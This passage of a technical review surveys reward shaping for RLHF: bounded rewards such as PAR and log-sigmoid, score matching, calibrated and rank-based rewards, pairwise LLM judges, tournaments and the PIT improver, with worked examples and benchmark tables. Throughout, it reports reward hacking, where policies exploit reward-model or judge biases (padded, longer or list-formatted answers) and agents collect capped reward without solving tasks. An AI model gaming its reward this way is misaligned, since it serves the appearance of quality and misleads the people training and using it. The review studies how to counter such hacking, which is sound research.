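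π₀(y|x) · P(y is good)

With a KL weight of β = 1, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^u. This policy is π₀ conditioned on y being good if u = log P(y is good), which equals log σ(z) under the Bradley-Terry formula. Other values of β raise P(y is good) to the power 1/β.

In the paper's example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on log σ(z) multiplies it by 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to reliably distinguish two such responses, so a tenfold change would mostly amplify its errors.

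Both σ(z) and log σ(z) flatten far above the reference, but only σ(z) also flattens far below it. Raising a response from seven points below the reference to six points below increases the reward by 0.0016 under PAR and by 0.998 under the log-sigmoid. So PAR gives the policy almost no incentive to improve a very poor answer unless the improvement brings it near the reference. The log-sigmoid is bounded only from above and gives the most incentive to improve poor answers. Wang and colleagues therefore set a demanding reference for helpfulness, the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of a stock refusal.

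They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several KL weights. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two habits the raw reward had encouraged. The transformed reward needed smaller KL weights to reach the same distances, because it gives the model little incentive to change further once it saturates. It is therefore fairer to compare models at equal distance than at equal KL weight.

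The logarithm is also useful for combining rewards, because adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities. Suppose response A beats its references for helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, while response B has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw score differences have the same sum for both responses, but the transformed rewards favour A by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities treats the two judgements as independent once the prompt and response are known.

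### Matching a score instead of exceeding it

Both curves still rise everywhere, so a higher score always earns more. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that peaks at the reference's score:

−(r(x,y) − r(x,y_demo))²

Here y_demo is a demonstration, an answer good enough to imitate. The policy loses reward for scoring too high as well as too low. This table compares the rewards when the plain answer is the reference or demonstration. The last two columns give the factor by which the best policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer relative to the better one.

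| Reward | Plain | Better | Padded | Factor, β = 1 | Factor, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference z | 0 | 1 | 7 | 403 | 10^26 |
| Sigmoid σ(z) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.999 | 1.3 | 14.6 |
| Log-sigmoid log σ(z) | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.001 | 1.4 | 22.7 |
| Score matching −z² | 0 | −1 | −49 | 10^−21 | 10^−208 |

Only score matching ranks the padded answer last, but it also ranks the better answer below the plain one. If the better answer is used as the demonstration, it ranks first. Score matching therefore needs demonstrations as good as the answers we want, and it does not reward the policy for surpassing them.

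Rita and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. Without a KL penalty, maximising the score produced nearly perfect rewards but unnatural text. Score matching produced text that an AI judge found about as natural as that of a model trained to imitate the demonstrations, and it was better than that model at writing positive reviews. A carefully tuned KL penalty could also give good results, so the main benefit of score matching was that it needed less tuning.

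Their summarisation experiment shows that matching the score doesn't prevent padding, because a long summary can get the same score as a short one. The demonstrations averaged 40 tokens and scored 4.14 on the reward model. The policy's summaries scored almost the same, at 4.17, but averaged 138 tokens. When the team added length as a second quantity to match, the summaries averaged 39 tokens and scored 4.23. Maximising the reward without a KL penalty did not lead to obvious reward hacking on this task, so the experiment couldn't show that score matching prevents it. Rita and colleagues also warn that the method reproduces biases in the demonstrations' scores.

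### Several references and the taste for risk

If the reward is the score difference itself, training maximizes only the policy's average score. A bounded reward can also favor a safe answer over a risky one with the same average score, or the risky one over the safe one, and which it favors can depend on the choice of references.

Suppose the policy can open its response in two ways. A cautious opening always leads to a score of 3, while an ambitious one leads to 6 or 0 with equal probability. With one reference scoring 2, PAR gives the cautious opening a reward of 0.73 and the ambitious one an average of 0.55. Now suppose there are two references, scoring −2 and 6, whose average is still 2. The cautious opening then earns an average of 0.52 and the ambitious one 0.60, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting the reference score instead gives both openings an average reward of 1 in either case.

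The reversal occurs because σ is convex when the response scores below the reference and concave when it scores above. When a response scores below a strong reference, a chance improvement in its score raises the reward more than an equally large decline lowers it. The log-sigmoid is concave everywhere, so it favours the cautious opening whatever the references are.

With many references, counting wins becomes a practical alternative to the sigmoid. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) samples 100 responses per prompt from the starting model and rewards the policy with the fraction that its response outscores, counting ties as half. This calibrated reward always lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it, whereas the same scaling would turn PAR's curve into nearly a hard threshold. The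 three answers in the running example get 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 if the starting model writes them equally often. The padded answer still gets the highest reward, and with β = 1 the best policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the better one by 1.4.

Balashankar and colleagues then chose an attitude to risk by applying a further curve to the calibrated reward. The curve should give extra weight to the highest ranks if users will see the best of several samples, and the most weight to the lowest ranks if an attacker will keep sampling until the model produces something harmful. Compared with the best existing method, these curves raised win rates by up to 8% for the best of four summaries and up to 5% for the worst of several harmlessness samples. Without the further curve, the calibrated reward performed about as well as GRPO at the same distance from the starting model.

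*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses essentially the same reward in a method that can learn from stored responses. If ties are rare, the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model. The constant that makes the best policy's probabilities sum to one is then exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1), so the best policy makes no response more than 1/(β(1 − e^(−1/β))) times as likely as under the starting model. This limit is 1.6 times for β = 1 and about 10 times for β = 0.1. Results improved with more reference samples per prompt. PAR may need fewer because its sigmoid also depends on the size of the score difference, whereas counting wins against a single reference can give only 0, 0.5 or 1.

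### What the bound and the reference each contribute

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. PAR used ten references per prompt. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the win rates against the starting model are corrected for length.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
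| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% |

Training on the unshaped reward produced a policy that no longer gave usable answers. In one sample, a user asks for help with slides about chip design in aerospace and gets a string of grand technical phrases with no meaning. In another, a user asks how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with one to Las Vegas and gets a long description of Caribbean beaches. The 70-point gap between PAR and the unshaped reward therefore reflects this collapse, and is weak evidence of how much PAR improves a model whose training hasn't collapsed.

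Min-max scaling is a better comparison for isolating the reference's contribution. It computes

(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min)

from the lowest and highest scores seen so far, so it bounds the reward without using a reference response or a curve. If the range stayed fixed, it would have the same best policy as the raw reward with β multiplied by the width of the range. It nevertheless recovered almost all of the lost performance. PAR's further 3.8 points are the joint contribution of the reference and the curve, and on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions the sampling error of such a difference is roughly 2 points.

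PAR's advantage was clearer in longer training. During a second pass through the data, its win rate stayed high while those of min-max scaling and WARM declined. Fu and colleagues also tested the unshaped reward with the KL weight raised to 0.1. This reduced reward hacking and brought the reward-model score close to PAR's, but the win rate was still lower, so a heavier KL penalty does not fully replace the curve.

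Two ablations show that PAR needs both the sigmoid and the reference. Subtraction without the sigmoid performed much worse than PAR, so the reference alone did not prevent reward hacking. The sigmoid without subtraction, σ(r), also did much worse, even when PAR used only one reference. Scores for each prompt include an arbitrary offset, and σ(r) is sensitive to it. If the reward model added 10 to every score in the running example, σ(r) would give all three answers a reward above 0.99999, and the policy would have almost nothing to learn from. Subtracting the reference's score removes the offset, so the answers' scores fall on the steep part of the curve. Wang and colleagues likewise found that subtraction alone changed nothing and that the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw reward.

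One reference was enough to place the curve. PAR's win rate followed nearly the same path with one reference as with ten.

Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's win probabilities with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the reward model's probability reached about 0.8, after which the judged win rate fell. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. Above that lead, the PAR reward can rise by at most another 0.2, while the raw score can keep growing. The padded answer, at 0.999, is well within this unreliable range.

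A bound limits how much reward the policy can gain by hacking, but hacking can still increase its reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), PPO agents trained on two non-language tasks with a provably capped total reward. They learned to collect reward without solving either task, even though solving the task would have given them more at every setting checked.

### The variance theorem

Fu and colleagues say that PAR stabilises training partly by reducing variance, and they support this with a theorem about the return. The return at a token is the sum of all rewards from that token onward, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, the discount. The critic learns to predict this sum. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the theorem states that

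variance of the return ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

The experiments used γ = 0.999, for which the theorem's bound on the variance of the return is one million. That bound allows for a reward near 1 or −1 at every token of an endless response, but PAR gives its reward only once, at the last token. Apart from the small KL terms, the return is therefore a single number between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most 0.25. The theorem is correct, but its bound is four million times larger than that, too loose to explain anything about these runs.

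The variance bound of 0.25 holds for any final reward between 0 and 1, with or without a reference, so even this bound does not favour PAR in particular. If the policy writes the running example's three answers equally often, the variance is 9.56 for the raw scores and 0.042 for PAR's rewards. Dividing the raw scores by about 15 would reduce the variance just as much. That would make the critic's targets smaller but would not improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

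The critic's loss was lower and steadier under PAR than with the unshaped reward. Part of the drop is automatic, because the loss is a squared error and so shrinks with the square of the reward's size. Smaller targets may still help in practice, since an inaccurate critic causes large, erratic policy updates. That would fit the good results of min-max scaling.

### Other models and algorithms

A second set of experiments covered four models and three algorithms, using helpfulness dialogues as the data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a critic but doesn't limit the size of each update. The table shows how the win rate against the starting model changed during training.

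| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped declines after about 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving | Unshaped falls to 40%; PAR stays near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped falls to zero; PAR stable | Unshaped falls to zero; PAR improves modestly | Both decline slightly near the end |
| Llama3.1-8B | Unshaped collapses; PAR stays above 60% | Both stable | Unshaped falls from 68% to 52%; PAR ends near 62% |
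| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Unshaped ends near 84%; PAR near 81% |

PAR prevented every collapse in the table, all of which happened with algorithms that use a critic. It had a smaller effect under GRPO, where it slowed the Llama model's decline but didn't stop it. The Qwen model did slightly better under GRPO without PAR.

GRPO's normalisation probably explains part of this, because dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation undoes much of the flattening. Suppose three responses lead the reference by 5, 6 and 7 points. PAR gives them rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but after normalisation their advantages are −1.37, +0.36 and +1.00. Normalising the raw scores would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The policy therefore keeps getting strong updates on a part of the curve that was meant to be flat. GRPO also applies its KL penalty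 after normalising, so shrinking the rewards does not give the penalty more relative weight. Fu and colleagues' PPO includes the penalty in the reward before normalising the advantages.

To check the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the paper's authors rated 200 pairs of responses from the PPO runs with PAR on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, and each agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the pairs. This supports the judge's overall win rate for PAR, but the sample included no responses from the unshaped runs, so it did not test the difference between PAR and the unshaped reward.

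Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on peak performance, the win rate of the best checkpoint saved during a run. Its main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, so it matters less when training stops. Someone who tests checkpoints often enough could get most of the same quality with the unshaped reward by stopping before performance drops. Direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, also did better than PAR in several of these experiments. On the Llama model, its win rate was about 74%, against 62% for GRPO with PAR.

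## Judges that compare two responses directly

A pairwise judge reads both responses before giving a verdict, so the verdict can depend on the specific differences between them. A win probability computed from two separate scores contains no information beyond those scores.

Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves, and two otherwise similar answers give 22:10 and 23:10. A model that scores each answer alone may find nothing wrong with either and give both a 7. A judge that reads them side by side can see that at least one is wrong and focus on the time.

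Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that absolute scores become less useful as a policy improves. The policy's answers grow more alike, and their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the team repeatedly scored the answers to one example query, the scores for the same answer varied about as much as the scores for different answers. GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small when the scores are close together.

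Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that irrelevant features a judge likes sway pairwise verdicts more than absolute scores. Reading two answers together draws attention to their differences, including those that don't matter.

Pairwise verdicts also don't have to be consistent with any set of separate scores. If A scores one point higher than B, and B one point higher than C, then A must score two points higher than C. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a 0.73 chance of beating B, B a 0.73 chance of beating C, and A a 0.88 chance of beating C. A pairwise judge could give the same probabilities for the first two pairs but give A only a 0.6 chance of beating C, or even prefer C.

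### One comparison, step by step

The judge is usually a language model. It reads instructions, the user's prompt and the two responses, labelled A and B. It may also read a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to that prompt. In *ArenaRL*, the policy is an agent that plans trips or researches questions, and the judge also reads the agent's reasoning and tool use.

Many judges write a critique of both responses before deciding. They are often trained to do this by reinforcement learning on pairs with a known human preference, and they receive a reward of 1 when their verdict matches it. A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with human ones and found flaws in the critiques behind 20–30%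 of correct verdicts. In one example, the judge picks the better account of the French Revolution but calls both factually correct, missing the errors in the worse one.

The verdict is A, B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes rewards of 1 for beating a reference answer, 0 for matching it and −1 for losing to it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use 1, ½ and 0. GRPO's normalisation makes the two scales equivalent. The reward can also be the probability that the judge assigns to the label "A". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, warn that this probability often collapses when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. The critique has probably already settled the winner by then, which leaves the probability near 0 or 1.

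Judges also have a position bias, meaning they tend to favour either the first response or the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore run every comparison in both orders and add the scores. Suppose a response deserves a 7 and the reference a 7.5, but the judge gives an extra point to whatever it reads first. The response wins 8 to 7.5 when it comes first and loses 7 to 8.5 when it comes second. The totals are 15 for the response and 16 for the reference, so the reference correctly wins. If the judge only picks a winner without giving scores, contradictory verdicts from the two orders average to a tie.

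Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random needs no extra calls, but it turns position bias into noise. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that, for stronger judges, using both orders worked better than choosing one at random. Neither method corrects a bias toward some quality of the response, such as its length.

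Finally, the training program turns the verdicts into advantages. Suppose the policy writes eight responses, of which three beat the reference, one ties and four lose. The mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.93, so the advantages are +1.21 for a win, +0.13 for the tie and −0.94 for a loss. A stronger reference changes which responses win, so its effect doesn't cancel as it does when the reference's score is subtracted. If all eight responses win, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

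### From verdicts to rewards

When the judge compares each of the eight responses with a single reference, they can receive at most three different rewards. Comparing the responses with one another separates them more finely but usually takes more compute.

| Scheme | What determines the reward | Comparisons for eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| One outside reference | Win, tie or loss | 8 |
| n outside references | Number of references beaten | 8n |
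| All pairs | Share of the other seven beaten | 28 |
| Single elimination | Rounds won | 7 |
| Swiss system | Wins over three rounds, then opponents' wins | 12 |
| Double elimination | How long the response lasts before a second loss | 14 |
| Seeded single elimination | Rounds survived, with seeds from a first set of comparisons | 14 |

Judging both orders doubles every figure. Absolute scoring takes eight calls if the judge gives each response one overall score.

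Wang, Zhu and colleagues present multiple references, which they call anchors, as an alternative that requires fewer comparisons than judging all pairs. For a group of eight responses, this holds only with three anchors or fewer. Eight anchors require 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 for all pairs. In large groups, a fixed number of anchors requires fewer comparisons than all pairs, because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group's size with anchors and with its square for all pairs.

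A single-elimination tournament needs few comparisons, but its results depend heavily on the draw. With eight responses and a random bracket, the two best meet in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best then finishes with no wins. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the effect of the draw in *Tournament-GRPO* by repeating the tournament with new draws and adding up the points. Zhang and colleagues instead seed the bracket by comparing the policy's greedy response, one of the eight, with each of the other seven. They then pair the highest seed with the lowest, and so on.

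*ArenaRL* converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. After normalisation, the best of eight always gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, however small the difference in quality. So ranking alone doesn't solve the problem of enlarged noise. If the eight responses are equally good, the policy still gets a full-sized update from an arbitrary order. Ranking helps only to the extent that the judge's comparisons are more reliable than its scores.

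### Cyclic preferences

Suppose a judge compares the three answers in the running example, two at a time. It prefers the better answer to the plain one because it is more informative, the plain answer to the padded one because it is more direct, and the padded answer to the better one because it looks more thorough. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores for the individual answers can reproduce them.

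The reward then depends on the scheme. With three answers in a single-elimination tournament, one goes straight to the final.

| Scheme | Plain | Better | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer as reference | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Better answer as reference | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padded answer as reference | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| All pairs, share of wins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tournament, plain goes straight to the final | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
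| Tournament, better goes straight to the final | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Tournament, padded goes straight to the final | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each of the three answers ranks first under one choice of reference. The padded answer wins when the better answer replaces the plain one as the reference, even though that change looks like an improvement. In the tournament, the answer that skips the first match always wins. Comparing all pairs gives the answers equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the verdicts, which Xu and colleagues recommend for ranking models, would also give the three answers equal scores.

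Wang, Zhu and colleagues break cycles by asking the judge about each pair several times and choosing the order that agrees with the most votes, which is called the Kemeny rule. Suppose the judge prefers the better response to the plain one by 8 votes to 0, the plain one to the padded one by 7 to 1, and the padded one to the better one by 5 to 3. The order better, plain, padded agrees with 18 of the 24 votes, and no other order agrees with more than 14. Each response's reward is the number of responses ranked below it, so the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If the judge voted only once per pair and produced the same cycle, three orders would tie and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

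Xu and colleagues measured how often judges' preferences are inconsistent in this way on AlpacaEval's instructions. They took responses from three models at a time and had the judge compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were about equally good. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, where all the responses in a group come from the same policy. A group of eight responses contains 56 sets of three, so GPT-4-Turbo's rates would mean two to five inconsistent sets per group.

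*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that pairwise judges produced more cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, when they reasoned in writing before answering, even though their verdicts were more accurate. Some cycles may reflect real trade-offs between qualities, but weaker judges produce them more often, which suggests that many are errors.

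### One reference compared with absolute scores

MiniMax used a single reference for tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. Its own models and outside models wrote candidate references, and a Swiss-system tournament picked the most suitable one for each prompt. The judge favoured long answers. Correcting this bias before training often failed, so MiniMax monitored answer lengths during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy began to exploit the bias.

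Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a pairwise judge improves on an ordinary reward model. They trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same human preferences, though the judge also learned from written explanations. They then used each to train another Llama model with GRPO. In the single-reference version, the reward was the judge's probability that the response beat the policy's current greedy response. The table gives results for policies that reason before they answer.

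| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins over all others in the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins over several anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

The first three columns are benchmarks of open-ended requests, and the last two test knowledge and mathematics. Comparison with one reference did slightly better than the ordinary reward model on two benchmarks and slightly worse on three, while comparison with several responses did better on all five. The two versions that used several responses also replaced probabilities with plain verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the additional responses. Asking for eight votes per comparison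 raised the AlpacaEval score to 40.0 for all pairs and 41.3 for anchors. Adding anchors helped at first, but performance levelled off or fell slightly once there were hundreds.

*ArenaRL*'s comparison of schemes also suggests that one opponent is too few. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on travel planning with groups of eight. Before reinforcement learning, its plans beat those of a strong closed model 16.4% of the time. The win rate rose to 27.8% when the greedy response was the only opponent, 28.3% with a Swiss system, 30.2% with double elimination, 32.5% with seeded single elimination and 32.9% with all pairs, which took twice as many comparisons as seeded single elimination.

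### Tournaments compared with absolute scores

In *ArenaRL*, reinforcement learning with the seeded tournament and groups of sixteen raised the win rate on travel planning from 16.4% to 41.8%, while GRPO with absolute scores left it unchanged. On research questions, the tournament-trained agent produced valid answers 99% of the time and won 64.3% of the comparisons where it did. The GRPO agent produced valid answers 17% of the time and won 25.2% of those comparisons.

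These gaps overstate the benefit of comparison. The tournament judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, but the judge that gave absolute scores read only the answer. The experiment therefore changed the evidence as well as the form of judgement. One of the two models that graded the final results was also the training judge, although the automatic grades agreed with human grades 73.9% of the time.

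On writing tasks, the tournament averaged 80.3 points across three benchmarks, against 73.6 for GRPO and 73.0 for GSPO, a related algorithm that also used absolute scores. The exception was open-ended question answering, where GSPO scored 80.1 and the tournament 79.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge, which ranking its answers better can't expand.

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, keeping the judge, rubrics and number of training steps the same for every reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports using web search. GDPO, one of their absolute baselines, normalises the scores for each criterion separately before combining them. The table shows overall Deep Research Bench scores for two-response matches after one and two passes through the data.

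| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, one overall score | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Absolute, score per criterion | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Absolute, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
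| Eight tournaments | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Comparison was clearly ahead after one pass, but after two passes GDPO had caught up with the all-pairs method. The best tournament, which used groups of four and eight repeats, reached 55.1. It beat the all-pairs method by 4.52 points, which is Yang and colleagues' headline gain, and beat GDPO, the strongest baseline, by 4.38.

The number of tournaments had an erratic effect. Using three gave the best result after one pass and the worst after two, while the score with four rose by almost nine points from the first pass to the second. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The comparison also favors the tournament method, because its best result was picked from ten settings while each baseline was tried only once.

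The same model judged both training and the main evaluation, but Yang and colleagues also had a different model grade policies from the first pass. The tournaments in this test, which compared four responses at a time, still beat the all-pairs reward in every setting, scoring 38.6 to 43.1 against 35.5. The best absolute reward scored 33.5. The differences were much smaller on a benchmark of medical questions, where the best two-response tournament scored 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best absolute reward 50.6.

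Comparison also took far longer than absolute scoring. One pass of training took an average of 11.5 hours with absolute scores, 67.8 hours with three tournaments and 88.6 hours with all pairs. A single tournament needed only seven calls but still took 59.7 hours, probably because each call covers two long reports and each round has to wait for the previous one. Yang and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, so their results don't show which does best in a given amount of time.

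### Ranks without a pairwise judge

Tournaments change two things: the judge sees several responses together, and the policy learns from their order instead of their scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested only learning from order. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, and GOPO replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from +2 for the highest score to −2 for the lowest. Because the ranks come from scores, cycles can't arise.

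For the running example's scores of 2, 3 and 9, GRPO's advantages are −0.86, −0.54 and +1.40, while GOPO's are −2, 0 and +2. Ranking stops the padded answer's extreme score from pushing the better answer's advantage below zero. But GOPO still ranks the padded answer first and gives it a larger advantage than GRPO does.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GOPO and with GRPO, and had GPT-5 compare their responses after equal numbers of training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and how random the sampling was. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

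Part of this speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses, GOPO's advantages are typically 1.31 times as large as GRPO's, which acts much like a higher learning rate. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's policy also moved away from the reference policy faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or with GRPO's learning rate raised to match, would show more clearly how much the ranks themselves help.

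### Comparing responses on each criterion

*MatrixReward* keeps the verdicts for different qualities separate. For each prompt, a language model writes three to five criteria in advance. The judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion, which takes 112 calls for eight responses and four criteria. These comparisons give each response a win rate for each criterion.

The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses well and don't duplicate one another, and combines these weights with importance ratings set in advance. It then constructs two imaginary responses, one with the best weighted result on every criterion and one with the worst. If a real response is at distance D⁺ from the best and D⁻ from the worst, its reward is

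D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

The paper's example compares eight poems on four criteria. The strongest poem has distances of 0.013 and 0.232, so its reward is 0.95. The weakest poem's reward is 0.07.

Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with their own versions of the earlier methods. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, used absolute scores in these experiments.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
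|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MatrixReward* | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| All pairs, as in *RRC* | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| All pairs, converted to ranks | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 61.5 |
| *ArenaRL*, using all pairs | 76.0 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| *Tournament-GRPO* | 76.6 | 33.7 | 59.6 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| *MatrixReward*'s formula with absolute scores | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
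| DAPO | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| GOPO | 62.6 | 31.5 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 53.5 |

In the most informative comparison, comparing responses directly raised *MatrixReward*'s average by 5.2 points over a version that used absolute scores in the same formula. Converting win rates to ranks made almost no difference. GOPO did worse than GRPO, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because GOPO ranked combined scores for separate criteria while GRPO used one overall score.

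Nearly all of the advantage over absolute scoring came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which grade a model by comparing its answers with another model's. *MatrixReward* beat the best absolute method by 17.1 points on AlpacaEval and 7.8 on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.8 on WildBench and 1.7 on WritingBench. On WildBench, DAPO beat three of the four other pairwise methods. The same model was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences when comparing two answers.

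Judging each criterion separately used many tokens for a small gain. *MatrixReward* used 2.0 billion judging tokens, compared with 0.58 billion for *RRC*'s all-pairs reward and 0.07 billion for DAPO. Asking for the verdicts on all criteria in one call cut the total to 0.52 billion and lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. A plain weighted average of the separate win rates scored 59.8, while asking for one overall verdict per pair scored 61.8.

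## Putting the reference response in the model's input

When a pairwise judge is used to train a policy, normally only the judge reads the reference response. An improver is a policy that also reads the reference and uses it as a draft to rewrite. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) introduced PIT, short for "implicit self-improvement", which appears to be the first method whose stated goal is to maximise the quality gap between a response and a reference response that the model has read. PIT learns what counts as an improvement from human preferences, so nobody has to describe it in a prompt.

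### How PIT trains an improver

PIT uses the same preference data as ordinary RLHF. Each example has a prompt x, a response y_w that a labeler preferred, and a response y_l that the labeler rejected. The team divided the examples into three equal parts, one for each stage of training.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to write the better response after reading the worse one, by minimising

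−log π(y_w | x, y_l)

Ordinary fine-tuning would leave the worse response, y_l, out of the model's input. Also training the model to make bad rewrites less likely, such as writing y_l after reading the better response, y_w, lowered performance.

The second stage trains a gap reward model, r_gap(x, y₁, y₂), to score how much better response y₁ is than response y₂ for prompt x.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, which aims to maximise

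average of r_gap(x, y, y_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π(y|x, y_ref)

Here π₀ is the improver from the first stage, so it reads the draft too. In the first of this stage's two rounds, the drafts are the dataset's responses, both y_w and y_l. In the second, they come from a separate policy that the team had already trained with ordinary RLHF and kept fixed while training the improver.

When a user asks a question, the RLHF policy writes the first draft. The improver is as large as that policy, so running both takes about twice the memory.

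### Why the gap model needs identical pairs

At first the team trained the gap model only to rank r_gap(x, y_w, y_l) above r_gap(x, y_l, y_w). The model learned to ignore the reference and score the first response by itself, as an ordinary reward model would. Scoring y_w higher than y_l was enough to get the order right, so the loss didn't train the model to use the reference.

The team fixed this by adding pairs in which the response and the reference are identical. The gaps should then have the order

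r_gap(x, y_w, y_l) > r_gap(x, y_w, y_w) ≈ r_gap(x, y_l, y_l) > r_gap(x, y_l, y_w)

Suppose y_w is the better answer from the running example, with a score of 3, and y_l is the plain answer, with a score of 2.

| Response | Reference | Gap if the model ignores the reference | Gap by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Plain | 3 | 1 |
| Better | Better | 3 | 0 |
| Plain | Plain | 2 | 0 |
| Plain | Better | 2 | −1 |

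The loss has a term, −log σ(difference), for each of the five pairs of rows whose order is known. Two of these terms compare rows with the same response but different references: the first row with the second, and the third with the fourth. A model that ignores the reference gives both rows in each pair the same number, so each of these two terms stays at log 2, or about 0.69, however well the model scores responses.

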